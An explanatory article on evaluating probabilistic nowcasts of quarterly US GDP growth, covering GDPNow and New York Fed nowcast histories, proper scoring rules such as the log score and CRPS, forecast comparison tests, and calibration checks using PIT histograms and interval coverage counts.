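# Evaluating density nowcasts of quarterly GDP growth: scoring rules, calibration, and what scale and skew tell us in recessions

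## What is a density nowcast of quarterly GDP growth?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces over a period, and its quarterly growth is the usual measure of how fast the economy is expanding or shrinking. Statistical offices publish it late, so forecasters produce nowcasts, which are estimates of growth in the current or just-ended quarter made before the first official figure appears. Most nowcasts are single numbers, but a density nowcast is a probability distribution, from which a user can read the chance that growth is below zero, above 4%, or in any other range. Németh and Hadházi (2024), in *Generating density nowcasts for U.S. GDP growth with deep learning*, motivate density nowcasts with the view of Alan Greenspan, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, that a central bank has to consider the spread of possible outcomes as well as the most likely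 one.

### The lag, and the data that fill it

In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) normally publishes an advance estimate of quarterly GDP growth about a month after the quarter ends, then a second and a third estimate at roughly monthly intervals. For the first quarter of 2026 (written 2026:Q1), the three dates were 30 April, 28 May and 25 June, according to BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026). Early in a quarter, there is no official growth figure for either that quarter or the previous one. The New York Fed described this gap in *Just Released* (2016) when it introduced its nowcast in April 2016. The official figure for the current quarter was not due until the end of July, and growth in the previous quarter was still unknown. A government shutdown in 2025 delayed the first figure for the third quarter until 23 December, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd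 Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025).

BEA reports growth at an annual rate, which is the quarter's change compounded over four quarters. If q is quarterly growth, the annualised rate is (1 + q)⁴ − 1, so an annualised rate of 2.0% means quarterly growth of about 0.5%. Dividing the annualised rate by four is a good approximation for rates this small but a poor one for large rates.

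Monthly figures on employment, retail sales, industrial production, construction and trade come out well before GDP does. They are awkward to use because GDP is quarterly, there are many monthly series to choose from (the St. Louis Fed's FRED-MD database holds 134), and the series come out on different days. In the middle of a month, a forecaster typically has employment figures for the previous month but foreign trade figures only for the month before that. In a table with one column per series, the columns therefore end at different rows, which forecasters call the ragged edge.

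The information set is everything available on the day of the nowcast. It grows with every release, so two nowcasts of the same quarter made six weeks apart differ in difficulty, and a fair comparison of two models must give both the same information set. Németh and Hadházi define three information sets for each quarter, based on the month of the quarter in which the latest edition of FRED-MD came out.

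### One quarter, release by release

GDPNow, a model at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, is a public example of the process. It forecasts 13 components of GDP from monthly source data, using statistical forecasts to fill in missing months, and adds up the component forecasts without judgmental adjustment, according to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026). It produces only a point nowcast.

GDPNow's nowcast for 2026:Q1, for example, started late. In January 2026 the model was still estimating growth for 2025:Q4, for which BEA had not yet published any figure. On 26 January it put annualised growth in 2025:Q4 at 5.4%, and by 19 February its estimate had fallen to 3.0%. The next day BEA published a figure of 1.4% for that quarter, and the Atlanta Fed issued its first nowcast for 2026:Q1. This was only 69 days before the advance estimate for 2026:Q1, compared with the usual gap of about 90 days.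 The table tracks the 2026:Q1 nowcast from then on, with dates and explanations from the Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What moved the nowcast | Annualised growth, 2026:Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | First nowcast for the quarter | 3.1% |
| 6 March | Consumption growth nowcast down from 2.8% to 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 12 March | Investment growth nowcast up from 6.8% to 8.9% | 2.7% |
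| 23 March | Construction spending report; fixed investment growth nowcast down from 3.1% to 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 April | Retail sales and a manufacturing survey; lower consumption | 1.9% |
| 2 April | Trade report; net exports subtract 0.76 points instead of 0.23 | 1.6% |
| 7 April | Lower consumption and investment | 1.3% |
| 29 April | Last nowcast; higher investment offsets lower net exports | 1.2% |
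| 30 April | BEA's advance estimate | 2.0% |

The forecast error, which is the outcome minus the point nowcast, was +0.8 percentage points, compared with −1.6 the quarter before. The point nowcast of 1.2% on 29 April did not show how likely an outcome of 2.0% was, or whether a contraction was still possible.

The path has been no smoother since. For 2026:Q4, the Atlanta Fed's (2026) slides show GDPNow at 1.9% on 27 November, 3.1% on 1 December and 1.8% on 4 December, all annualised. Nowcasts also differ across models. *GDPNow Goes Gangbusters* (Chinn, 2026) found GDPNow's 5.1% for 2026:Q3 well above other nowcasts on 17 September. BEA's advance figure for that quarter was 3.4%, which it raised to 4.3% a month later (Chinn, 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*), so the outcome also depends on which release is used.

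Data from many quarters give a better picture of how large the errors usually are and how much they shrink as information arrives. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what the model would have produced each week from 2006 onwards, using the data as they stood at the time. From 2006:Q2 to 2019:Q4, its mean squared error against the advance estimate was 2.2 two months before the release, 1.5 one month before and 1.3 on the last day. The typical miss, measured by the square root of these figures, fell from about 1.5 annualised percentage points to 1.1. Over the ten quarters from 2020:Q4 to 2023:Q1, the typical miss on the last day was about 2.8 points, slightly worse than a month earlier. Uncertainty bands based on the earlier errors would have been less than half as wide as needed. However, averages over a few turbulent quarters are fragile.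 In 2022:Q1, the last nowcast was 4.1% and the advance estimate was −1.4%, and that miss alone accounts for about two-fifths of the total squared error for those ten quarters.

### Location, scale and skew

Location, scale and skew describe most of what matters about a density. Location is where its centre lies. Scale is how spread out it is, usually measured by the standard deviation. Skew is its asymmetry. A density with negative skew has its longer tail on the side of low growth.

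Suppose the density nowcast is a normal curve centred on annualised growth of 2.0% with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. The chance of negative growth is then 16%. The next table changes one feature of this curve at a time. The skewed cases use a two-piece normal, which joins the left half of one normal curve to the right half of another at the mode, the highest point. When the mode m is above zero, the chance of negative growth is 2a/(a + b) × Φ(−m/a), where a is the left-hand spread, b is the right-hand spread and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

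| Density (annualised growth) | Chance of growth below 0 | Chance of growth below −4% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, centre 2.0, standard deviation 2.0 | 16% | 0.1% |
| Location lowered to 1.0 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Scale raised to 3.0 | 25% | 2.3% |
| Negative skew, mode kept at 2.0 (a = 3, b = 1) | 38% | 3.4% |
| Negative skew, mean and standard deviation both kept at 2.0 | 16% | 0.6% |

Lowering the location makes every bad outcome more likely. Raising the scale does too in this example, but it also makes very good outcomes more likely. The two skewed rows have the same shape but differ greatly, because lengthening the left tail while holding the mode fixed also lowers the mean. When the mean and standard deviation are restored to their original values, the probability of a contraction hardly changes, but the probability of a severe contraction rises about fivefold. A claim that skew has raised the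 risk of recession is therefore incomplete without a statement of what was held fixed.

Skew also makes the mean, median and mode of a density differ, and any of the three can be used as the point nowcast. The mean is the probability-weighted average, the median has half the probability on either side, and the mode is the most likely value. In a normal density they are equal. In the skewed density with a = 3 and b = 1, the mode is 2.0%, the median 0.7% and the mean 0.4%. If growth then comes in at 1.0%, the forecast error is −1.0 percentage points when the mode is the point nowcast and +0.6 when the mean is. Németh and Hadházi use the mean.

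The choice of units also affects skew. A quarterly fall of 10% is −34.4% at an annual rate, while a quarterly rise of 10% is +46.4%. Because compounding stretches the upper side more than the lower, a density that is symmetric in quarterly growth has some positive skew in annualised growth. The effect is negligible in ordinary quarters, but it grows with the density's scale, so it is larger in the quarters where people look for asymmetry.

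### The standard benchmark

Most nowcasting studies measure new methods against the dynamic factor model. Because employment, output, orders and sales tend to move together, a few unobserved common factors can account for much of their movement. The model is yₜ = μ + Λfₜ + eₜ, where yₜ holds the series in month t, μ their averages, fₜ the factors, Λ the strength of each series' link to each factor, and eₜ the movement specific to each series. The factors depend on their own past plus a random shock. GDP enters as an unobserved monthly series, and its quarterly growth is a weighted sum of five monthly growth rates in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. An algorithm called the Kalman filter estimates the factors from the data available on the day and skips missing values, so it can handle the ragged edge. When a figure comes out, its difference from the model's prediction is the "news", and the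 nowcast moves by the news times a weight. On 7 July 2023, for example, weak manufacturing surveys and trade data lowered the New York Fed's nowcast for 2023:Q3 by 0.6 annualised percentage points.

In the basic version, all the shocks are normal with constant variance, and the density nowcast is a normal curve. In a simplified case, the nowcast before a release has mean m and variance P, and the release is a noisy reading x of growth, with noise of variance R. After the release, the mean is m + [P/(P + R)](x − m) and the variance is PR/(P + R). The new variance doesn't depend on x. With P and R both equal to 4, the standard deviation falls from 2.0 to 1.4 whether the release matches the prediction exactly or is the worst on record.

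So the scale shrinks as the quarter goes on, and by the same amount every quarter, because it depends on which series have been released, not on their values. At a given point in the release calendar, it is the same in a boom as in a slump, apart from small changes when the forecaster re-estimates the parameters. The skew is always zero, and the released values change only the location. Richer models let the scale, and in some cases the skew, respond to those values as well.

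### Who publishes densities

The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast is the clearest official example. The bank launched it in April 2016, suspended it in September 2021 after volatile pandemic data disrupted the model, and introduced a redesigned version in September 2023. The new version comes out on Fridays with bands that should contain growth with 50% and 68% probability. It was still being published this autumn, when Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) charted the 23 October edition. The two bands summarise a density and show its scale much better than its skew, which a reader can detect only if the point nowcast is off-centre. The Atlanta Fed's chart also shows a range around GDPNow, but that range comes from the highest and lowest forecasts in a survey of private economists. It measures disagreement between forecasters, which can be small even when all of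 them are very uncertain.

Central banks also publish fan charts, which are forecasts with shaded probability bands that widen over the coming years. Some banks, including the Reserve Bank of Australia and the European Central Bank, have based the width of the bands on the size of past errors, while others use a model. Del Negro and Dogra (2026), two New York Fed economists, drew bands at five levels from 50% to 90% around a forecast of the natural rate of interest to 2028. Fan charts extend much further ahead than a nowcast. For the current quarter, densities whose skew can vary come mainly from researchers such as Németh and Hadházi, who produce theirs by sampling many predictions from neural networks.

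People who use a density nowcast in a recession want to know whether changes in its width or skew are informative. In the reconstruction by Almuzara and colleagues, the nowcast for 2008:Q4, the deepest quarter of the Great Recession, fell from an annualised 1.4% in early September to −2.6% just before the advance estimate of −3.8%. The 68% band was initially 3.3 points wide and then narrowed. For 2009:Q3, when the recovery began, the band started out wider, at 4.6 points, but the final error was no larger, at +1.0 points compared with −1.2 for 2008:Q4. Two quarters are too few to show whether the extra width was warranted. Németh and Hadházi make a stronger claim for asymmetry, that in critical periods it signals the direction of the nowcast's error.

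## How does a scoring rule grade a whole distribution?

A density nowcast is a curve and the outcome is a single number, so one quarter can rarely show that a density was wrong. If a nowcast puts a 10% chance on growth below zero and quarterly growth comes in at −0.4%, the nowcast may still have been good. Evaluators therefore need many quarters and a scoring rule, a formula that turns each density and its outcome into a number. They average these scores and prefer the model with the better average. Most claims that one model's wider or more lopsided densities beat another's rest on such an average, and the choice of formula can decide which model wins.

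### Why the rule has to be proper

The most natural formula, the linear score, is a bad one because it rewards forecasters for pretending to be more certain than they are. The score is the height of the density at the outcome, so a forecaster does well by having put a lot of probability near the right answer. Suppose a forecaster believes that quarterly growth is normal with mean 0.5% and standard deviation σ, but publishes a normal density with the same mean and standard deviation s. The expected score is 1/√(2π(σ² + s²)), which rises as s falls. With σ = 1.5 percentage points, the honest density earns 0.19 on average, a density with s = 0.5 earns 0.25, and the expected score approaches its upper limit of 0.27 as s goes to zero.

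A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by publishing a distribution other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if publishing any other distribution lowers the expected score. Let S(F, G) be the expected score of forecast F when the outcome comes from distribution G, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if S(G, G) ≥ S(F, G) for every F and G. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way to grade probability forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Brier's rule for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

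An improper rule rewards dishonest forecasters, and it also distorts the densities that computer models issue, because researchers choose and tune models by looking for the best average score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, demonstrated this with 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each consisting of five runs of a weather model. For each forecast, they centred a normal density on the average of the five runs and set its standard deviation to a multiple r of the spread among them. The runs agreed with each other too closely, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars against a typical spread of 2.13, so a sensible r had to be well above 1. Under the four proper rules they tried, the best average scores came from values of r between 1.62 and 2.41. Under the linear score, the best value was 0.05, which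 shrinks a spread that was already too narrow to a twentieth of its size.

Another improper rule averages the squared error over all the values simulated from a model's density. The rule is easy to adopt by mistake because it resembles the mean squared error. This average equals the squared error of the density's mean plus the density's variance, so reducing the variance without changing the mean always improves the score. The squared error of the mean alone is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to every density with the same mean.

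### Three proper rules

The log score is the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome:

LogS(F, y) = log f(y),

where f is the density of forecast F and y is the outcome. Higher is better. Many papers put a minus sign in front and treat lower values as better, so a reader has to check the direction before comparing tables.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the distribution function F(x), which is the stated probability that growth will be at or below x:

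CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x the density states a probability, the outcome settles whether the event happened, and the formula takes the squared gap, as Brier's rule does. Adding up the gaps over all thresholds gives the CRPS, and lower is better. An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

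where X and X′ are independent draws from the density. The first term is the average distance between the density and the outcome. The second is a credit for spread, without which the narrowest density would have too great an advantage.

For a normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) describes free software that computes both scores for this and many other distributions, including the two-piece normal.

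The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, so density and point nowcasts can be compared directly. GDPNow's last nowcast for 2026:Q1 was 0.8 annualised percentage points too low, so its CRPS is 0.8. A normal density with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1.1 points would have scored 0.48.

The quantile score grades one quantile of the density and ignores the rest. If q is the forecast of the quantile at level τ, the score is

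QS(q, y) = τ(y − q) when y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) when y < q.

A lower quantile score is better. Researchers use the score with τ = 0.05 to grade growth-at-risk, the 5th percentile of the predictive distribution. At that level, each point of growth below the forecast q adds 19 times as much to the score as each point above it. This asymmetry makes the rule proper. If the true distribution is G, the slope of the expected score with respect to q is G(q) − τ, so the expected score is lowest where the true probability of growth at or below q is τ. The CRPS is twice the average quantile score over all levels from 0 to 1.

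### Why honesty is the best policy under the log score and the CRPS

Suppose the forecaster believes G, with density g, and publishes F, with density f. Under the log score, the expected loss from publishing F instead of G is

∫ g(x) log g(x) dx − ∫ g(x) log f(x) dx = ∫ g(x) log[g(x)/f(x)] dx.

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, ∫ g log(f/g) is at most ∫ (f − g), which is zero because both densities integrate to 1. The divergence is zero only when f and g are the same.

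For the CRPS, fix a threshold x. The forecaster believes that growth will be at or below x with probability G(x) and states F(x). The expected squared gap is

G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = (F − G)² + G(1 − G).

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster publishes, so publishing F instead of G raises the expected loss, summed over all thresholds, by ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx. This is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

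The log score penalizes false confidence much more than excessive caution. A forecaster who believes the standard deviation is 1.5 but publishes 0.5 loses 2.90 of expected log score, while one who believes 0.5 but publishes 1.5 loses 0.65. Under the CRPS, the loss is 0.13 percentage points in both cases, because swapping F and G leaves the integral unchanged. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, only the CRPS and a family of close relatives have this symmetry.

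### Two forecasts, an ordinary quarter and a collapse

The table compares two hypothetical forecasts of quarterly growth, both normal with mean 0.5%. Forecast A has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and forecast B has one of 1.5. The table shows their scores at an ordinary outcome of 0.6% and at a collapse of −2.2%, which is −8.5% at an annual rate. The quantile score is for the 5th percentile, which is −0.3% for A and −2.0% for B. The last column gives the number of ordinary quarters over which A's better scores would offset its worse score in one collapse.

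| Rule | A at 0.6% | B at 0.6% | A at −2.2% | B at −2.2% | Ordinary quarters per collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.25 | −1.33 | −14.81 | −2.94 | 11.0 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 2.42 | 1.90 | 2.3 |
| Quantile score, 5% (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.78 | 0.22 | 19.0 |

Under every rule, A scores better in the ordinary quarter and B scores better in the collapse, but the margin depends on the rule. The log score of a normal density contains the term −z²/2, where z is the miss in standard deviations. The collapse is 5.4 standard deviations from the centre of A and 1.8 from the centre of B, so this term lowers A's score by 14.6 and B's by 1.6. Under the CRPS, the average distance from the density to the outcome is almost the same for both, 2.70 for A and 2.74 for B. B scores better because the CRPS subtracts more from that distance when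 the density is wider, 0.85 for B against 0.28 for A.

Far from the centre of the distribution, the CRPS grows one for one with the miss, while the log score worsens with the square of the miss. If growth had been −4.9%, a miss twice as large, A's CRPS would have roughly doubled to 5.1 and its log score would have dropped to −58.5.

The log score compares forecasts by ratios, while the CRPS compares them by differences in probability. Forecast A gives growth of −2.2% or less a chance of about one in 30 million, and forecast B gives it 3.6%. These probabilities differ by only 0.036, and the CRPS uses the squares of such differences. A model can therefore be wrong about the chance of a deep contraction by a factor of a million with very little effect on its CRPS. The log score depends on the density at the outcome, and B's density there is about 140,000 times A's.

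### Which rule to use

Suppose a long history contains only these two kinds of quarter. B has the better average log score once collapses make up more than about 8% of quarters, while A has the better average CRPS until they reach about 30%. If one quarter in ten is a collapse, the two rules rank A and B differently, and more data will not change that. Waghmare and Ziegel point out more generally that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution would score best on average, and neither A nor B is the true distribution.

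The main argument for the log score is that it depends only on the density the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that nothing else should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, and showed that, under regularity conditions, every proper rule with this property is a version of the log score. Gneiting and Raftery explain that, for two fully specified forecasts, the difference in total log score is also the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the factor by which the data should multiply the odds of one model against the other. Each ordinary quarter in the example multiplies the odds on A by about 3, and the collapse multiplies the odds on B by about 140,000. That would be the right response if A and B were the only candidates, since A makes the collapse practically impossible.

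But real candidates are all approximations, which makes it less attractive to let one quarter outweigh ten. In the air pressure forecasts, choosing r by the log score gave the widest densities of any rule, with r = 2.41 against 1.62 for the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery attribute this to cases in which the five runs almost coincided, so the density was a narrow spike unless r was large. They found the CRPS less sensitive to extreme cases. Meteorologists also like the CRPS because it gives credit for near misses. If growth is 0.6%, a density concentrated around 0.8% gets a better CRPS than an equally narrow one around 3%, even if both put almost no probability on 0.6%.

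Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, conclude that the choice between these two properties is ultimately subjective. In research on recessions, the log score can depend on a handful of quarters, while errors in small probabilities hardly affect the CRPS. A result that holds under both rules is therefore more convincing than one that holds under only one. Evaluators who care more about some outcomes or errors than others can also use the weighted scores that Allen (2023) implements in *Weighted scoringRules*, or the asymmetric score in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020).

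A density gets its best log score when the outcome falls at its mode and its best CRPS when the outcome falls at its median, so the best outcome also differs between the two rules when the density is skewed. In the earlier two-piece normal with spreads of 3 and 1, the mode was 2.0% annualised and the median was 0.7%. In the same quarter, a skewed density can therefore score close to its best under one rule and slightly worse under the other.

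The CRPS also depends on the units, and is roughly four times as large for annualised figures as for quarterly ones. Switching from quarterly to annualised figures lowers each forecast's log score by about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 4, but doesn't change the difference between two forecasts' log scores.

### Scoring a set of simulated draws

Many models do not produce a formula for their density. A Bayesian model usually produces thousands of draws, each a possible value of growth, and the neural networks of Németh and Hadházi also produce sets of predictions. The CRPS needs no more than that. With m draws X₁, …, Xₘ, it is

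(1/m) Σ |Xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|.

If a nowcast consists of four draws of quarterly growth, −0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, and the outcome is −0.2, the average distance from the draws to the outcome is 0.70. Subtracting half the average distance between draws (counting each draw's zero distance to itself), which is 0.325, gives a CRPS of 0.375.

With so few draws, this is too harsh because the double sum includes the zero distance between each draw and itself, which understates the spread. For independent draws, dividing by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m² removes the bias and gives 0.27. With thousands of draws, the correction is negligible and computing time matters more, because 10,000 draws make 100 million pairs. Jordan and colleagues avoid the double sum by sorting the draws, which gives an equivalent formula with a single sum.

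The log score is harder to compute from a set of draws, because the draws have no density. The usual remedy is a kernel estimate, which places a small normal curve on each draw and averages the curves. A common rule of thumb sets the width of the curves, called the bandwidth, at 1.06 × s × m^(−1/5), where s is the standard deviation of the draws. This works tolerably in the middle of the distribution, where every point has many draws nearby. A point in the tails may have none, and the estimate there depends on how far the curve around the nearest draw extends.

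Forecast A shows how large the error can be. Out of 10,000 draws from A, the lowest will typically be about −1.4%, and the rule of thumb gives a bandwidth of 0.084. An outcome of −2.2% is more than nine bandwidths below the lowest draw, so the estimated log score is around −50 instead of the correct −14.8. Doubling the bandwidth changes the estimate to around −19. With the original bandwidth, a new set of draws would give an estimate of about −65 if its lowest value were −1.3%, or about −33 if it were −1.6%. The CRPS computed from the same draws would be 2.42, give or take about 0.01.

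Bayesian models can often avoid this problem. Each draw of the model's parameters implies a density with a known formula, often a normal curve, and averaging those curves gives a smooth estimate that extends properly into the tails. In simulations where Krüger and colleagues knew the true density, this method needed only 50 parameter draws to beat a kernel estimate based on 20,000 draws under the log score, and 150 to beat it under the CRPS. They then applied both methods to 74 one-quarter-ahead density forecasts of US GDP growth from 1996:Q2 to 2014:Q3, running the same simulation 16 times. With few draws, the kernel estimate's average scores varied substantially from run to run. The averaged curves gave the most stable scores.

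In milder cases the two methods give similar log scores. Jordan and colleagues scored forecasts for the four quarters of 2014 with 20,000 draws, and in the worst quarter the averaged curves gave −4.01 and the kernel estimate gave −3.97. The kernel estimate is least reliable when the outcome is extreme, and those quarters dominate an average log score.

A third approach is to fit a normal curve to the mean and standard deviation of the draws and take the log score of that curve. This approach is stable, and Krüger and colleagues report that much existing work uses it. The rule uses only the density's mean and variance, so it is proper but not strictly proper. A skewed density and a symmetric one with the same mean and variance get identical scores in every quarter, which makes the approach useless for studying skew.

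### From average scores to a test

To compare two models over n quarters, let dₜ be the first model's score minus the second's in quarter t, and let d̄ be the average of these differences. Both models have to cover the same quarters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that averages over different sets of cases reflect the difficulty of the cases as well as the forecaster's skill, so an average CRPS for a sample that ends in 2019 is hard to compare with one for a sample that includes 2020. Using the difference dₜ also avoids a problem with skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

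The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It asks whether d̄ is further from zero than chance would explain. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …),

where γ₀ is the variance of dₜ and γₖ is its covariance with its own value k quarters earlier. Researchers cut off the sum after a few terms. If the models have equal expected scores, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, and values beyond ±1.96 count as evidence of a difference at the 5% level.

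That approximation assumes that the score differences have the same mean and variance throughout the sample, and that their covariances depend only on the number of quarters between them and shrink quickly as that number grows. The variance must also be finite, and n must be large enough for the average to be close to normal. Recessions make all of these assumptions harder to defend, because score differences jump when the economy changes sharply. Under the log score, a single jump can be larger than all the other differences put together.

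The test also doesn't account for how the models produced their forecasts. This is a problem when one model is a special case of the other, as a constant-scale model is of a model with changing scale. If the extra feature is worthless, the two models' forecasts converge as the estimation data accumulate, the differences shrink towards zero, and the normal approximation can fail. A later test by Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White avoids this by estimating each model on only a fixed number of recent quarters, so that estimation error never vanishes.

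The test can easily mislead, as forecasts A and B show. In a sample of 39 ordinary quarters and one collapse, the average difference in log score is 0.76 in favour of A. If the quarters are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.32 and DM is 2.3, so A is significantly better. With two collapses in the 40 quarters, the average difference is 0.43, the standard error is 0.45 and DM is just under 1, so the difference is no longer significant. The result depends on whether collapses are as frequent in the sample as in the long run, and the number of recession quarters matters more for that than the total number of quarters.

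### Different faults, the same score

A scoring rule ranks forecasts without showing what is wrong with them. Suppose quarterly growth is normally distributed with mean 0.5% and standard deviation 1.0. A forecast with the right mean and a standard deviation of 1.5 is too wide, one with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.73 is too narrow, and one with the right standard deviation but a mean of 1.0% is too optimistic. Each has an expected log score between 0.12 and 0.13 lower than that of the true distribution. A forecaster who knew only the scores could not tell whether to widen the density, narrow it or move it.

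A forecast can score better than its competitors and still be poor. Krüger and colleagues separate comparative assessment, which is the purpose of scores, from absolute assessment, which looks for signs that a model is misspecified. A model's average score doesn't show whether the model is poor, because the best achievable score depends on how unpredictable growth is.

For rules where lower is better, Waghmare and Ziegel split the expected score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration measures how far the stated densities are from the distributions of outcomes that follow them. Discrimination measures how much those outcome distributions differ from one forecast to another, and uncertainty is the inherent difficulty of the forecasting problem. A forecaster who published the correct long-run distribution of growth every quarter would have no miscalibration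 and no discrimination. Estimating the parts requires knowing how growth turns out after each kind of forecast, which is difficult with four outcomes a year.

A difference in average score is also ambiguous when the models differ in skew. A model with a long left tail can outscore a symmetric model because the tail was there in the right quarters, or because adding the tail lowered the mean and growth happened to be weaker than the symmetric model's centre.

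## How can one check that the stated probabilities are right?

A good average score does not show that growth falls below zero in one quarter out of ten when a forecaster gives that event a 10% chance. Agreement of this kind between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. It is hard to check directly because the density changes every quarter, so evaluators first put all the outcomes on a common scale. They use the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the probability that the density gave to growth at or below the outcome:

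u = F(y).

### Computing the PIT

For a normal density, the calculation takes one subtraction, one division and a lookup in a normal distribution table. The table below uses a standard deviation of 1.1 annualised percentage points, the typical last-day error of the New York Fed's reconstructed nowcasts before 2020. The first two point nowcasts come from that reconstruction, and the third comes from GDPNow.

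| Quarter | Point nowcast | Advance estimate | Miss in standard deviations | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008:Q4 | −2.6% | −3.8% | −1.09 | 0.14 |
| 2022:Q1 | 4.1% | −1.4% | −5.00 | 0.0000003 |
| 2026:Q1 | 1.2% | 2.0% | +0.73 | 0.77 |

The first and third values are unremarkable. The second is so small that it is evidence against the density by itself, which a single quarter rarely provides. The PIT for a skewed density is calculated the same way, using that density's distribution function. In the two-piece normal with mode 2.0 and spreads of 3 and 1, growth of 1.0% has a PIT of 1.5 × Φ(−1/3) = 0.55. For a set of simulated draws, the PIT is the share of draws at or below the outcome.

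If the density is right, the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The PIT is at or below p exactly when growth is at or below the density's p-quantile, F⁻¹(p), which happens with probability F(F⁻¹(p)) = p. This holds for a density of any shape, so PITs from very different quarters can go into one histogram, which should be flat.

Successive PITs should also be independent, as Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997) proved in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* for forecasts one period ahead. The joint density of all the outcomes is a product of one-period densities, each conditional on the past. Converting outcomes to PITs divides each factor by the forecaster's density for that period. If the forecasts are right, every ratio is 1, so the PITs are independent and uniform. The same paper gives a reason to check whether a density is right as well as whether it beats a rival. No score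 can rank two wrong densities correctly for every user, because different errors harm different users, but the right density is the best choice for all of them among forecasts that use the same information.

### What each fault does to the histogram

When the forecaster's density f differs from the true density g, the PITs have the density

π(u) = g(F⁻¹(u)) / f(F⁻¹(u)),

a formula that Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, use to link calibration with scoring. The histogram is high where the forecaster gave outcomes too little probability and low where the forecaster gave them too much. The expected loss of log score from using f instead of g equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PITs from a uniform distribution.

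The next table applies the formula to four faulty forecast densities, all normal. In the first three rows, true growth is also normally distributed. In the last row, it follows the two-piece normal with spreads of 3 and 1, and the forecast density has the right mean and standard deviation but no skew. A calibrated forecast would have 20% of its PITs in each column.

| Fault | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Log score lost |
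|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location half a standard deviation too high | 37% | 23% | 18% | 14% | 9% | 0.13 |
| Scale a third too small | 29% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 29% | 0.22 |
| Scale 50% too large | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Negative skew missed | 20% | 16% | 18% | 24% | 21% | 0.05 |

A location that is too high makes the histogram slope down, because outcomes fall too often in the lower part of the density. A scale that is too small makes it U-shaped, and one that is too large makes it hump-shaped. If the density leaves out negative skew, the histogram has a shallow wave. Most outcomes from a negatively skewed distribution fall somewhat above its mean, so the fourth bin is too full. The excess of very low outcomes doesn't show, because the first bin also counts less extreme ones.

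With 44 quarters, each of the five bins should hold 8.8 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The missed skew changes each bin's expected count by less than two, so the histogram has almost no chance of revealing it. Getting the skew this badly wrong also worsens the log score only slightly.

### Counting the misses of an interval

The simplest formal check is to count how often growth falls outside a stated interval. If a 95% interval has correct coverage and misses are independent, the number of misses in 44 quarters follows a binomial distribution with mean 2.2. The probability of no misses is 10%, of five or more is 7%, and of six or more is 2.2%. A conventional test at the 5% level would therefore reject the interval only if there were six or more misses.

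This range is wide enough that poor forecasts can pass. A 95% interval that really covers only 90% of outcomes misses twice as often as stated, but it produces six or more misses, and so fails the test, only 27% of the time. If it covers only 80%, it fails about nine times in ten.

The binomial calculation also requires misses to be independent. If they always came in adjacent pairs, as they might in a recession that lasts half a year, a correct interval would produce six or more misses about 9% of the time instead of 2.2%. So several misses in one episode, such as 2020, are weaker evidence against the interval than the same number scattered over a decade.

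Total coverage can be right when the skew is wrong. In the last row of the table above, growth falls below the 95% interval 4.2% of the time and above it 0.3% of the time. The total of 4.5% is close to the nominal 5%, so the interval would look well calibrated however much data we had. Checking the skew requires counting low and high misses separately, and in 44 quarters we would expect only about one on each side, half the total.

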